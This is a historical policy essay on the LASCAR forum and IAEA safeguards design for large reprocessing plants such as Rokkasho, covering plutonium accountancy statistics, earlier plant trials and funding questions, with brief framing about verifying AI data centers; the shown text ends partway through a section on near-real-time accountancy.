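# The LASCAR forum: designing safeguards for large reprocessing plants in advance, and what it suggests for AI data centers

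## Why large reprocessing plants were hard to verify

LASCAR (Large Scale Reprocessing Plant Safeguards) was an advisory forum that met from 1988 to 1992. Five states, Euratom and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used it to work out how inspectors could verify a plant that separates tonnes of plutonium a year. The plant that prompted the work, at Rokkasho in northern Japan, was still being planned. If governments ever agree to limit what happens inside very large AI data centers, whoever verifies those limits will face some of the same problems. Both kinds of site run around the clock and hold commercial secrets, and their owners will not want to rebuild them to suit an inspector.

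### From counted items to flowing liquid

A reactor turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium. To recover it, a reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel and chemically separates the plutonium and the remaining uranium from the fission products, the highly radioactive remains of split atoms. The plant's customers want the plutonium for new reactor fuel, but a bomb maker could also use it without further enrichment or irradiation, so the IAEA's safeguards glossary classes it as "direct use" material.

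Spent fuel arrives as assemblies, which are bundles of metal rods. Workers identify each assembly and store it under water in a pond. This is the easy part to inspect, because assemblies can be told apart and monitored by camera. In a handbook on inspecting each type of nuclear facility, the IAEA (1985) saw no problems at this stage beyond those also found at a power station's own pond.

Next, a machine shears the rods into short pieces, which go into nitric acid. The fuel dissolves, leaving the cut pieces of metal tube, called hulls, as waste. The material has now passed from what the glossary calls item form (units that can be identified one by one) to bulk form (loose liquid, gas or powder), so counting no longer works. The only way to know how much plutonium a liter of solution holds is to measure it.

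The first good place to measure the plutonium is the input accountability tank, which receives the dissolved fuel. Until then, the plutonium content is an estimate based on reactor calculations. The IAEA handbook describes the tank as the only point in the fuel cycle where anyone can determine what the spent fuel contained. The operator reads the liquid level from a pressure difference and uses an earlier calibration of the tank to convert it to a volume. A laboratory then analyzes a sample for its plutonium concentration, and multiplying the concentration by the volume gives the amount of plutonium. A mistake in the calibration, the pressure reading or the sampling causes an error in the plutonium figure, and everything downstream depends on that figure.

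The solution goes from the tank to chemical separation. One stage removes the fission products, another separates the plutonium from the uranium, and further cycles purify each of them. This happens behind thick shielding because the early streams are too radioactive for people to approach. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, reports that the streams change composition and concentration many times. Some plutonium stays in pipes and filters after a shutdown. Operators recover part of this "hold-up" during maintenance and some only when they dismantle the plant.

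The purified plutonium nitrate solution reaches a second measuring tank at the output. Once the operator has turned it into oxide powder and sealed the powder in cans, inspectors can again count items and make good use of seals and cameras. At Rokkasho, as the Office of Technology Assessment points out, the solution runs by pipe to a separate conversion plant, so the liquid stage lasts longer. Small amounts of plutonium also leave stuck to the hulls, in fine particles on filters, in recycled acid and in liquid waste.

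The IAEA handbook lists many ways a state could steal plutonium from its own plant, including putting dummy fuel in the storage pond, leaving some fuel undissolved to recover later, routing liquid around the input tank, misstating a volume and reporting an accidental spill that never happened. The handbook also says that nobody can really prove there is no bypass pipe out of the process area. Inspectors therefore kept checking that the material going into that area matched the material coming out.

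### What inspectors have to establish

Safeguards are the inspections, measurements and records that an international body uses to check that nuclear material does not go to weapons. The IAEA, founded in 1957, applies them under agreements with states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The operator keeps the accounts, the host state reports them, and the IAEA verifies them, as an auditor would. The IAEA's handbook compares its working assumption to that of airport security, where staff check every bag without suspecting any particular passenger.

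Western Europe has a second inspectorate, Euratom, which is the European Community's nuclear body. It safeguards all civilian nuclear material in the member states, including France and Britain, under Community law. As nuclear-weapon states, those two countries have no duty to open their plants to the IAEA and have volunteered only some of them. The IAEA had therefore learned little from the large civilian plants that existed before Rokkasho. The Office of Technology Assessment's table lists Euratom as the only international inspectorate at one British plant at Sellafield, which had a capacity of 1,500 tonnes of fuel a year.

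The IAEA assumes a state could make a first bomb from 8 kg of plutonium, which it calls a significant quantity. It has to detect the diversion of that amount quickly. By its estimate, turning plutonium metal into bomb components might take only 7 to 10 days, so discovering a diversion at the end of the year would be much too late. The IAEA set itself a goal of detecting the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month. For plutonium still in spent fuel, the goal was three months, since the diverter would have to reprocess it first.

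The main tool is material accountancy, a form of bookkeeping. Inspectors divide the plant into a few areas, typically the pond and input tank, the chemical process, and the product store. For each area, they calculate how much plutonium should be there at the end of a period by taking the amount present at the start, adding what came in, and subtracting what went out as product or waste. The difference between this amount and the amount they measure is called material unaccounted for, or MUF.

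Suppose an area starts with 20 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg, ships 95 kg and discards 1 kg, so 24 kg should remain. If the measured amount is 22 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kg. Theft could cause this difference, but so could a badly calibrated tank or plutonium stuck in a pipe. Ordinary measurement error also makes the MUF almost never exactly zero, so inspectors have to judge whether it is larger than measurement error can explain.

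Containment and surveillance (seals, cameras and sensors) backs up the material accounts by showing whether anyone has moved or touched something. It works well on cans and fuel assemblies but much less well on liquid in a closed pipe.

The traditional way to check a plant's nuclear material accounts was to stop the plant, clean it out and measure everything. In the mid-1980s the IAEA expected this to happen about twice a year, too infrequently on its own to meet a one-month goal, so it also relied heavily on inspectors. For a plant designed to process 200 tonnes of fuel a year, the IAEA handbook gives a figure of about 850 inspector-days a year, most of them spent in continuous attendance while the plant is running. The comparable figure for a factory making ordinary low-enriched uranium fuel was 70 to 80.

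### The plants that came first

The IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant in 1969, at West Valley, New York. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), a history written for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes the inspection as modest. The United States had volunteered fuel from two reactors as a test case. While the plant processed that fuel in two campaigns, IAEA inspectors lived near the site, attended the important measurements and copied the readings from the operator's instruments. The plant had a nominal capacity of 300 tonnes a year, but the IAEA observed only those two campaigns.

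The utilities that owned commercial fuel had, if anything, better arrangements. They were paying for plutonium and wanted to be sure they got it, so they sent independent agents to watch the measurements. Eventually the agents took diluted samples to their own laboratories. The IAEA later adopted much the same procedures, which Ehinger and Johnson trace to these commercial contracts. Their main lesson from West Valley is that inspectors needed more measurements of their own. The plant was already running when inspections began, so nobody had the chance to design it with inspection in mind.

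The next plant, at Karlsruhe in West Germany, ran from 1971 to 1990. It was small, handling around 30 tonnes of fuel a year and yielding about 300 kg of plutonium. That is still more than 37 significant quantities, and the IAEA kept inspectors on duty or on call day and night. The plant's size made it fairly easy to learn. Pens recorded the state of the process on paper strip charts, which inspectors could read at a glance. Inspectors also copied out by hand the events recorded for 25 selected tanks. The data came from the operator and were not authenticated, but it would have been hard to fake many charts consistently. Ehinger and Johnson think that in this respect Karlsruhe was more transparent than the modern plants that followed, which keep the same information in databases.

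Karlsruhe also showed how plutonium can go missing from the accounts without any theft. The IAEA discovered that the operator was filtering samples before analysis, so specks of undissolved fuel were not measured. Inspectors came to suspect that plutonium in the specks was contributing to the gap between the reactor's figure for plutonium shipped and the plant's figure for plutonium received. The specks also ended up in the high-level waste, which added to the MUF in the process area. The quantities were certainly very small, but measuring them was virtually impossible, and people still argue about how much there was.

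Barnwell, in the United States, should have been the first big test. It was designed to process 5 tonnes a day for 200 to 250 days a year, or at least 1,000 tonnes annually. It would have run continuously, whereas West Valley had run in short campaigns that let inspectors close the accounts quickly. American laboratories tested a good deal of new safeguards equipment at Barnwell. But a presidential directive suspended commercial reprocessing in 1977, and the plant closed in 1983 without the IAEA ever having to safeguard it in full operation.

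That left Tokai, on Japan's Pacific coast. Its nominal capacity was 210 tonnes a year, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Joint determination for reprocessing of special nuclear material of United States origin* (1981), but its actual throughput was about 100. Construction started in 1971 and trial operation in 1977, according to World Nuclear News' *Decommissioning plan for Tokai approved*, and by the time the plant fell idle in 2006 it had reprocessed a little over 1,000 tonnes. Rokkasho was designed to reprocess that much in less than a year and a half.

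### TASTEX, the trials at Tokai

Tokai became a test site for safeguards because of a dispute between Japan and the United States. The plant was finished just as the Carter administration turned against reprocessing. Japan needed American consent because it wanted to reprocess fuel of US origin, and the two countries' nuclear agreement required them to determine jointly that safeguards on that fuel could be effective.

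In July 1977 three senior State Department officials set out the choices for Japan's Tokai plant in *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility* (Smith, Holbrooke and Nye, 1977). Under one option, Tokai would start up as designed and serve as a test bed for advanced IAEA safeguards. They estimated that this would cost about $15 million and delay the plant by no more than six months. Changing the chemistry so that the plant did not produce pure plutonium could cost up to $400 million, including interest and debt payments on idle facilities. They acknowledged that under the cheaper option even technically perfect safeguards could not stop a state from ending the inspections and keeping the plutonium. The department preferred a middle course, in which the plant would start normally and a chemical experiment would follow. At the end of August Carter let the plant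 start without modification.

The test-bed idea survived as TASTEX, the Tokai Advanced Safeguards Technology Exercise. The United States convened it, and Japan, France and the IAEA took part. It ran from February 1978 to May 1981, according to *PNC activities in international safeguards cooperation*, by Tokai's operator. Its 13 tasks, listed in Tomikawa (2016), *Experiences of Safeguards Technology Development in JAEA*, together covered nearly every stage of the plant.

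| Part of the plant | What the TASTEX tasks tried out |
|---|---|
| Spent fuel receipt | Surveillance and underwater cameras with a crane monitor; gamma scanning to estimate how heavily the reactor had used the fuel |
| Hulls | Measurement of nuclear material still clinging to the metal |
| Input and output tanks | Electronic pressure gauges for liquid level; load cells to weigh the solution; an isotope "spike" to calibrate the input volume; two cross-checks on the input figures, from the plutonium-to-uranium ratio and from isotope patterns |
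| Samples and analysis | Resin beads for sampling; a K-edge densitometer, which finds plutonium concentration from the way a solution absorbs X-rays; high-resolution gamma spectrometry |
| Process area and plutonium product | Near-real-time accountancy; continuous monitoring of product flow, tank levels and valves |

Several of these techniques worked well. The electronic gauges, or electromanometers, measured volume much more accurately than the water-filled tubes they replaced. The resin beads let inspectors send samples to distant IAEA laboratories. Monitoring the solution in the process tanks gave inspectors extra assurance that the plant was operating as declared.

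The most ambitious task was near-real-time accountancy, which means closing the material balance at short intervals while the plant runs, instead of waiting for a shutdown. In *An integrated Near-Real-Time Materials Accountancy Safeguards system*, Sawahata, Ikawa and colleagues (1981) reported that the scheme they proposed for Tokai would meet the IAEA's goals for both quantity and time. This was a feasibility study. Field testing followed, and routine use began only in 1991, thirteen years after the work started. Ehinger and Johnson explain some of the difficulties. The method requires knowing the size of each measurement error, but the operator had no reliable figures. It also requires reading every tank at the same declared moment while liquid keeps moving through the plant, and estimating the plutonium in pumps, pipes and evaporators, which nobody can measure directly. Inspectors also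 found the software hard to use.

In October 1981 the two governments exchanged texts on what should follow TASTEX. Japan committed to continuing the promising tasks, and both governments recorded their understanding that improvements at Tokai should not unduly hamper the plant's normal operation. The communiqué, published in the United Nations Treaty Series, also addressed future plants, in a passage that looks more important in hindsight. Japan already had a second reprocessing plant scheduled, and its government said it was ready to encourage designs that would make IAEA safeguards easier to apply.

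### What it cost to add safeguards afterwards

Tokai gave both governments good reason to think about design. At the time, an operator did not have to send the IAEA its design information until six months before a new facility began operating. By then the concrete was in place and the operator was probably already testing the equipment, so anything the inspectors asked for had to be retrofitted.

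In 1987 the IAEA drew up an improvement plan for Tokai with 28 near-term and long-term needs, some of them extensions of TASTEX. The work took about ten years, and in 1995 the IAEA was still consolidating what remained into 11 tasks. According to Ehinger and Johnson, the plan also showed that the IAEA did not understand the plant's operations well enough, that it had had little or no say in the early design, and that safeguards had not been a priority for the people who built and ran the plant. The first attempts at retrofitting had been unusable or too weak.

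Most of the obstacles were mundane. The instruments in the process tanks predated computer interfaces, so the plant had to replace them before anyone could collect their data automatically. Secure monitoring also needs cables from the instruments to the inspectors' own computers, and Ehinger and Johnson call adding such lines to a finished plant "nearly impossible". For years, inspectors received operating data on diskettes. An unattended sampling system would have saved them many hours of standing beside equipment, but installing an acceptable one at Tokai was judged too intrusive and too expensive. One inspector continued to cover each of the three shifts, with extra staff every month for an interim inventory check.

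Waste was another lasting burden. The IAEA had strongly recommended setting the leached hulls in cement, which would have made the plutonium on them practically irretrievable and allowed safeguards on it to end. Tokai did not do this, so the hulls stayed under safeguards as they accumulated. Until Japan built a store with remote handling in the early 1990s, the IAEA had the right to verify the hulls but little means of doing so.

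Solution monitoring proved extremely useful at Tokai despite the difficulties, and Ehinger and Johnson credit both the Japanese and the IAEA with steady improvement over more than 25 years. But the most valuable lesson they draw from the plant is that the two sides should start talking early enough to design the safeguards along with the facility rather than after it.

### The jump to Rokkasho

Japan decided in the 1980s to build the Rokkasho plant to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and the IAEA began work on it in 1987. Spent fuel of the kind Karlsruhe handled is roughly 1 percent plutonium by weight. At that ratio, Rokkasho would separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, or a thousand significant quantities. A 1 percent error in measuring a year's plutonium would be 3 kg at Karlsruhe, well under one significant quantity, and 80 kg at Rokkasho, about ten. The Office of Technology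 Assessment concluded in 1995 that conventional accountancy alone seemed unable to give high confidence of detecting the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium a year from plants that process much more than about 100 tonnes of fuel a year, roughly Tokai's capacity.

Newer plants would also be more automated. Adolf von Baeckmann, an adviser in the IAEA's safeguards department, saw good reasons for this in his 1990 article *Modern fuel cycle technologies and IAEA safeguards*, since remote handling saves money and protects workers from radiation. But it also makes the material harder for inspectors to reach. He thought inspectors would need to know more about how each plant worked and rely more on installed instruments, some of them belonging to the operator. Meanwhile, the IAEA's budget was barely growing, and daily inspection work was taking priority over development.

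The IAEA had no model or guideline to follow for a plant the size of Rokkasho. Ehinger and Johnson write that its only starting points were Karlsruhe and Tokai, which together processed about a sixth as much as Rokkasho would.

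## Setting up the forum: members, mandate and money

In 1987 the Japanese government offered the IAEA money to study how to inspect very large reprocessing plants. This was a voluntary payment on top of the member states' dues that mainly fund the agency. According to Hiroyoshi Kurihara's *The Conclusions of the LASCAR Forum* (1992), the money was for a detailed review of the relevant technology, to give the IAEA a basis for designing safeguards. Kurihara worked for the corporation that ran the Tokai plant.

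The IAEA would have struggled to pay for such a review itself. Three senior IAEA officials later reported that the amount of nuclear material under safeguards had almost doubled between 1986 and 1992, to 65,878 significant quantities, while the budget stayed very tight.

Japan had particular reasons to act in 1987. In April the company planning Rokkasho signed a contract with the French firm SGN for technology and the basic design, so it would soon have to make decisions about tanks and pipes. In November Japan and the United States signed a new nuclear agreement that gave advance American consent to reprocessing. ATOMICA (1998), a Japanese nuclear encyclopedia, lists both signings among the year's main events. *Air Transport of Plutonium Obtained by the Japanese* (Leventhal, Hoenig and Kuperman, 1987), a report critical of the agreement, noted that the consent would run for 30 years. Ten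 years earlier, Japan had needed American agreement on safeguards before it could start up Tokai. Under the new terms the United States would have fewer opportunities to insist on safeguards, so more would depend on the IAEA.

Ehinger and Johnson's Oak Ridge history traces the forum to widespread doubt that the IAEA was up to the job. Shirley Johnson, who inspected Tokai for the IAEA before co-writing that history, gives a more political account in an interview, Susan Cohen's *Safeguards for Reprocessing*. She says the Japanese and everyone else knew that the IAEA had never safeguarded such a large and complex plant and that tons of separated plutonium would be sitting there. Japan set up the forum in response.

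Japan and the IAEA could have worked the problem out between themselves, but neither had experience of a plant this big, while France and Britain did. An agreement between the two would also have reassured very few of the people who already doubted the IAEA's inspections. Two-party talks would have been simpler, though, and Japan would not have had to discuss its plans in front of other countries' reprocessing companies. Japan and the IAEA had to negotiate the inspection of Rokkasho anyway, and those talks started in 1988, according to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2019), a paper from the plant's operator and a French-owned contractor.

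### Who sat at the table

The members were France, West Germany (Germany after 1990), Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Euratom and the IAEA took part as the two inspectorates. More than 50 experts from governments, laboratories and industry were involved, including some from the companies that ran reprocessing plants. *Safeguards in the chemical separation area of a reprocessing plant* (1991), a conference paper from British Nuclear Fuels, explains that the states were chosen because each operated a large reprocessing plant, intended to operate one, or was developing safeguards techniques for such plants.

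Japan had the most at stake. After West Germany gave up its plant at Wackersdorf, Bavaria, in 1989, Japan was the only member that both planned a large reprocessing plant and had a treaty duty to open it to the IAEA. If the forum had concluded that nobody could inspect such a plant properly, Japan's plant at Rokkasho would have been in serious political trouble.

France was selling Japan the design, so a request from inspectors could become a problem for a French engineering firm. France and Britain were also building large plants of their own, at La Hague and Sellafield. Their governments could keep IAEA inspectors out of those plants, but not Euratom's, who would have to inspect whatever the two countries built. If the forum recommended something for Japan, people might expect it at the French and British plants too.

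The United States no longer had commercial reprocessing, but it qualified for the forum through its laboratories, which had developed much of the equipment tried out at Barnwell and Tokai. It also still had an interest in what happened to fuel of American origin. The IAEA needed a safeguards method it could afford and defend.

Including the plant operators was the most debatable choice. They knew how the process behaved from hour to hour and what would fit behind the shielding, and the IAEA's work at Tokai had suffered because it knew too little about either. But operators also have to make room for inspectors' instruments and lose production time to inspections, so they have a motive to call a demanding measure impractical.

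No state joined simply because it was worried. China and South Korea, Japan's neighbors, were not members. Johnson remembers Australia taking part "as a neighbour", but it does not appear in the membership lists that participants published in 1990, 1991 and 1992. Independent critics of reprocessing were not included either. A small group of countries that already had the technology could discuss it with less risk of spreading it, and every participant had something technical to contribute. But this limited membership also meant that the forum could do little to persuade outsiders. Twelve years after LASCAR finished, Greenpeace's *Planning for failure* (2004) still argued that the safeguards planned for Rokkasho would be unable to detect the diversion of large quantities of plutonium every year.

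### How the forum worked

LASCAR first met in Tokyo from 17 to 21 October 1988. Senior officials met once a year in a plenary session, chaired by the host country, to agree on the general direction. Working groups, each with a permanent chairman, met twice a year to do the studies. The British chaired Working Group 2B, which studied the chemical separation area, from just after the input measurement up to the measurement of the final products. Rotating the plenary chair kept any one government from running it for long, and the permanent chairmen gave the working groups the continuity they needed for technical work.

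The IAEA provided the secretariat, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's handbook *保障措置* ("Safeguards"). In *A Progress Report on LASCAR* (1990), John Jennekens of the IAEA and Takeshi Someya of Japan's Science and Technology Agency list three subjects for the forum: existing technology, development work under way, and areas that still needed research.

The third plenary took place in Avignon from 18 to 22 June 1990. The fifth and last was in Japan in May 1992, when the forum handed its completed report to the IAEA. Kurihara counts 19 plenary and working-group sessions. Since five were plenaries, the working groups held 14, or between three and four a year.

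### What Britain put in, and what Parliament could find out

A few opposition members of the British Parliament repeatedly asked ministers about LASCAR. The written answers in Hansard, Parliament's official record, show that the forum required only a small commitment from a member state.

The Department of Energy's safeguards office expected two of its staff to spend time on LASCAR. One of them went to the Tokyo meeting at a cost of about £2,900, the minister Michael Spicer told Parliament (Hansard, 26 January 1989). One official also attended a meeting at Sellafield from 27 February to 3 March (Hansard, 11 May 1989). The Foreign Office told Parliament that it had sent nobody to Tokyo and committed no resources (Hansard, 13 December 1988). Britain evidently saw LASCAR as a technical meeting rather than diplomacy.

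For comparison, Britain was spending about £1 million a year on safeguards research for the IAEA, according to Hansard for 2 March 1990. If each of LASCAR's 19 sessions had cost as much to attend as the one in Tokyo, one official's fares and hotels would have come to about £55,000 over four years. Salaries cost more, and the industry that inspectors would be checking paid a good part of them. The forum met eight times between June 1990 and July 1992, and Britain typically sent one official and two people from industry, according to Hansard for 10 July 1992.

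In another answer in Hansard for 13 December 1988, Spicer told an MP that the Tokyo meeting had not exchanged details of the inspection arrangements for the reprocessing works already running at Sellafield, because LASCAR was about future large plants. This made it easier for Britain to take part, since nobody would use the forum to reopen terms that Britain had already settled with Euratom. It also meant leaving out the details of how inspectors worked at one of the very few large plants then running.

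Participants exchanged information on the understanding that it would stay confidential. The government justified this by saying that the information it gave the IAEA about reprocessing safeguards was either commercially sensitive or had security implications. Companies would hardly have described their processes to competitors and foreign officials without confidentiality. But it also prevented outsiders from finding out which measures the experts had considered and dropped, or who had objected to them.

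Little was published while the forum was at work. In 1990 a minister, answering a member of parliament's question, said in Hansard that LASCAR did not report to that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, a five-yearly meeting of the treaty's members, because its work was unfinished. He placed a conference paper in the parliamentary library, presumably the progress report by Jennekens and Someya. British Nuclear Fuels presented a paper on Working Group 2B the following summer. The IAEA then published the forum's conclusions in the *Report of the LASCAR Forum* (1992), but not the discussions behind them.

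### Letting the inspected state pay

Ehinger and Johnson write that Japan funded LASCAR "in large part". Japan was therefore paying for a study of how it would soon be inspected, which raises the risk of capture, where an inspectorate comes to serve the interests of those it inspects.

A funder can capture a study without bribing anyone, because it can influence which questions the study covers and how long it goes on. The experts know who is paying, and many of them will hope for more work of the same kind. Also, no participant at LASCAR would obviously have gained from a negative result. The operators wanted to run their plants, France was selling one, and the IAEA would have had to tell its members that it could not do its job. Japan needed a positive result, and according to Kurihara, the forum's main conclusion was that a wide range of techniques was available for effective safeguards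 at the large commercial plants expected in the 1990s.

Japan took on a larger role after the forum ended. It lent the IAEA "cost-free experts", whose salaries the IAEA does not have to pay. Johnson says these experts became an integral part of the team working on Rokkasho, and that the Japanese government paid for about 60 percent of the Rokkasho safeguards project, including instruments and their installation. In the Oak Ridge history, she and Ehinger describe a strong national authority that actively influenced every aspect of the safeguards approach.

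Johnson regards all this as help. The visiting experts were also a channel to the Japanese operator and authorities, and according to the Oak Ridge history, an expert from the operator made communication between Vienna and Japan quicker and clearer. The IAEA badly needed the help, because when it first received design information for Rokkasho, it could not yet say what its safeguards would require. Most of the information it needed belonged to companies that, under the rules of the Tokai period, could have handed over only the legal minimum at the last permitted moment. A government that has paid for a study and whose engineers helped write it will also find it harder to dismiss the results as outsiders' demands.

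Paying for the study from ordinary dues would also have been unfair to countries with no nuclear power, which would have helped pay to work out how to inspect one very expensive Japanese plant. In 1989, only 31 of the IAEA's 113 member states had nuclear power plants running or under construction, as Hans Blix, its director general, told its general conference. The IAEA could instead have taken the money from inspections elsewhere.

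The forum had some protection against influence from Japan, its main funder. The IAEA ran the secretariat and received the report, and Euratom and the United States had their own reasons to want inspections that worked. Ehinger and Johnson report that some of the recommended measures later proved more expensive and technically demanding than the members had expected. Japan and the plant's operator shared those costs with the IAEA, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Japan was buying lenient treatment.

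One piece of LASCAR's advice does fit the worry about capture. To save money and space, the forum accepted that inspectors would sometimes have to share instruments with the operator or the state. Ehinger and Johnson say inspectors had to guard against the danger that a state familiar with their equipment could work with the operator to get around it. After the experience at Rokkasho, they recommend separate instruments for each party wherever possible. Still, the shared systems proved difficult and expensive to secure, so the advice looks more like a misjudgment than a favor to the operator.

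On balance, Japan's funding seems to have led to an elaborate inspection system rather than a weak one. But nearly all the evidence comes from people who took part. Because the discussions were closed, outsiders cannot tell whether the forum passed over tougher measures that Japan or the operators disliked.

### Advice that bound nobody

Japan had to accept inspectors because of its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, in force since December 1977, not because of LASCAR. Under such an agreement, the IAEA and the state also negotiate a "facility attachment" for each plant, which sets out what inspectors will do there. LASCAR had no formal part in that process. Jennekens and Someya describe its task as assisting the IAEA "through the provision of information and expert advice", and the British government called the result technical guidance.

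The IAEA was therefore free to ignore the report. Japan could help make a recommendation and still resist it in the negotiations over Rokkasho, and France and Britain made no commitments about their own plants. The people involved in Rokkasho did use the advice, though accounts differ on how much. According to the paper from the operator and its contractor, the findings were "utilized" to establish the plant's safeguards. Johnson writes only that Japan, the operator and the IAEA "kept in mind" what the forum had suggested.

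An advisory mandate suited the participants. Engineers could discuss an idea without committing their governments to it, and no parliament had to approve anything. France and Britain could share what they knew without first settling how much inspection they would accept themselves. The IAEA could start using the advice at once and drop parts of it if the plant's design changed. The drawback is that delegates can easily endorse a measure that someone else will have to install and pay for, whereas having to sign a commitment would give them more reason to ask what it will cost.

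### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

A few years earlier, a similar group of states had gone further and agreed on an approach to inspecting centrifuge plants, through the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. These plants enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas in connected groups of machines called cascades. A plant that makes fuel for power stations could also make uranium for bombs. The design of the machines is a commercial secret, and it could also help another country build a bomb.

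The dispute was about whether inspectors could see the machines. In the oral history *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a former IAEA official recalls that an inspector asked to enter the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands and was refused. Inspectors could work outside the halls that held the cascades, but he says they could not give any assurance from there that the plant was not diverting uranium or enriching it further than declared. Disagreements of this kind held up a standard approach for more than ten years, according to Mark Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017), a study based on American, British and German government papers.

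Six states with the technology started the project in November 1980 together with the IAEA and Euratom. They were Australia, Japan, the United States and the three partners in a joint enrichment venture (Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands). The three partners had great trouble forming a common position. By late 1981, Walker found, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors over Almelo.

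The project concluded on 4 February 1983, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*. Under its approach, inspectors would do much of their work outside the cascade halls but could enter the halls without warning a limited number of times. Joerg Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (1983), the project's own report, calls this "limited-frequency unannounced access". An operator who wanted to enrich uranium beyond the declared level could never rule out a visit, and inspectors would not spend long enough among the centrifuges to learn how to build one. All six governments then made diplomatic commitments to use the approach at their present and future centrifuge plants. Britain and the United States did so even though, as nuclear-weapon states, they had no treaty duty to accept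 inspection.

| | Hexapartite Safeguards Project | LASCAR |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | November 1980 to February 1983 | October 1988 to May 1992 |
| States | Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, United Kingdom, United States, West Germany | France, Germany, Japan, United Kingdom, United States |
| Inspectorates | IAEA and Euratom | IAEA and Euratom |
| Main question | Can inspectors enter the cascade halls, and on what terms? | Which techniques would allow effective inspection of a very large reprocessing plant? |
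| Result | An approach that all six states committed themselves to use | Information and expert advice for the IAEA |

Advice would not have solved the centrifuge problem, because everyone already knew that inspectors could learn more inside the halls than outside. Inspectors needed permission to enter, which only the states could give, and each state had reason to hold back if its competitors kept their own halls closed. The states needed a commitment that applied equally to all of them. Walker concludes that having several governments involved complicated the talks, but that the outcome was probably better than any the Dutch would have reached alone.

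The difficulty at Rokkasho was mostly technical. Japan accepted inspections, but nobody knew which instruments would work in a plant that had not been built. A binding agreement in 1992 would have committed everyone to methods that no inspectorate had tried on that scale.

Commitments are also hard to revise. Blix complained to the general conference in September 1989 that the IAEA was "not infrequently" unable to use its most advanced techniques, because some states would not accept any change to existing arrangements. LASCAR's advice did not create that problem, but it left the IAEA to negotiate every measure at Rokkasho with the Japanese government and the operator, and none of the forum's members had promised to pay if the bill was higher than expected.

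## Setting a detection goal and testing whether measurement can meet it

In 1977 the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a group of outside experts, proposed detection goals to the IAEA. For separated plutonium, the goal was to detect the loss of 8 kg within one month, with a detection probability of 90 to 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of about 5 percent. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, points out that the experts offered these numbers as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and that the IAEA accepted them on that basis.

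Cochran thinks the goals are too lax. He argues that a bomb needs much less than 8 kg of plutonium and that a state would need less than a month to turn plutonium oxide into bomb parts. But ordinary bookkeeping could not meet even the existing goals at a plant the size of Rokkasho.

### How large a loss shows up in the accounts

The calculation starts from the material balance:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

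Shipments here include waste. In the earlier example the MUF was 2 kg. Whether that is worrying depends on how much the MUF varies when nothing has been taken, which is usually measured by the standard deviation. In about two-thirds of such periods the MUF will be within one standard deviation of zero, and in about 95 percent it will be within two. A MUF of 2 kg is unremarkable if the standard deviation is also 2 kg. If the standard deviation is 0.5 kg, something has gone wrong, though it may only be a bad calibration.

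Inspectors then need an alarm level, the MUF above which they will investigate. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, an alarm level 1.645 standard deviations above zero means that an honest operator will set off the alarm 5 percent of the time. When somebody takes plutonium, the curve keeps its shape but its center moves up by the amount taken. For 95 percent of the curve to lie above the alarm level, the center has to be another 1.645 standard deviations higher. The smallest loss that inspectors can detect with 95 percent probability is therefore 3.29 standard deviations. They are less likely to detect a smaller loss, and the Office of Technology Assessment puts the chance at about 26 percent for a loss of one standard deviation.

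At Rokkasho, a 1 percent error on 8,000 kg of plutonium a year gives a standard deviation of 80 kg. The detectable loss is then about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. The Office of Technology Assessment assumed the fuel was 0.8 percent plutonium rather than 1 percent, and arrived at 211 kg, or 26 significant quantities.

If a state took exactly 8 kg in a year, the chance of an alarm from these accounts would rise only from 5 percent to about 6 percent, so inspectors would learn almost nothing from an alarm. To detect 8 kg with 95 percent probability, they would need a standard deviation of 2.4 kg, an error of about 0.03 percent.

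Taking more measurements does not solve the problem, because only random errors, which differ from one measurement to the next, partly offset each other. Systematic errors, such as those from a tank calibration that always reads slightly high, push every result the same way. For one method of measuring plutonium concentration in the input tank, the Office of Technology Assessment lists target errors of 0.6 percent random and 0.3 percent systematic. Suppose the plant fills the tank 400 times a year with 20 kg of plutonium each time. Over the year, the random errors combine to 2.4 kg and the systematic error to 24 kg, before adding errors in the volume measurement. In 1993 IAEA officials were still reporting biases of more than 1 percent in solution measurements, about ten times their goal.

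The calculation also assumes that inspectors know the standard deviation. If they set it too high, they miss real losses, and if they set it too low, they raise too many false alarms. Until the mid-1980s they often did not know it, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that they therefore rarely had firm grounds for challenging an operator's figures. The IAEA later began to estimate operators' errors itself, by measuring the same samples as the operators and comparing the results. By 1995 it had more than 50,000 pairs of measurements from various kinds of plants.

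### Closing the accounts while the plant runs

Near-real-time accountancy (NRTA), which Tokai had been testing since the TASTEX trials, reduces the amount of plutonium in each balance. The operator chooses a cutoff time, preferably when most of the plutonium is in tanks with good gauges. Instruments record the volume in each tank, and a laboratory measures the concentration in samples. The operator must estimate the plutonium in the remaining equipment, and Rokkasho's operator built scale models of the evaporator and the chemical separation columns to learn how. The total is the closing inventory for one period and the opening inventory for the next. Inspectors verify what they can, calculate the MUF and compare it with those from earlier periods.

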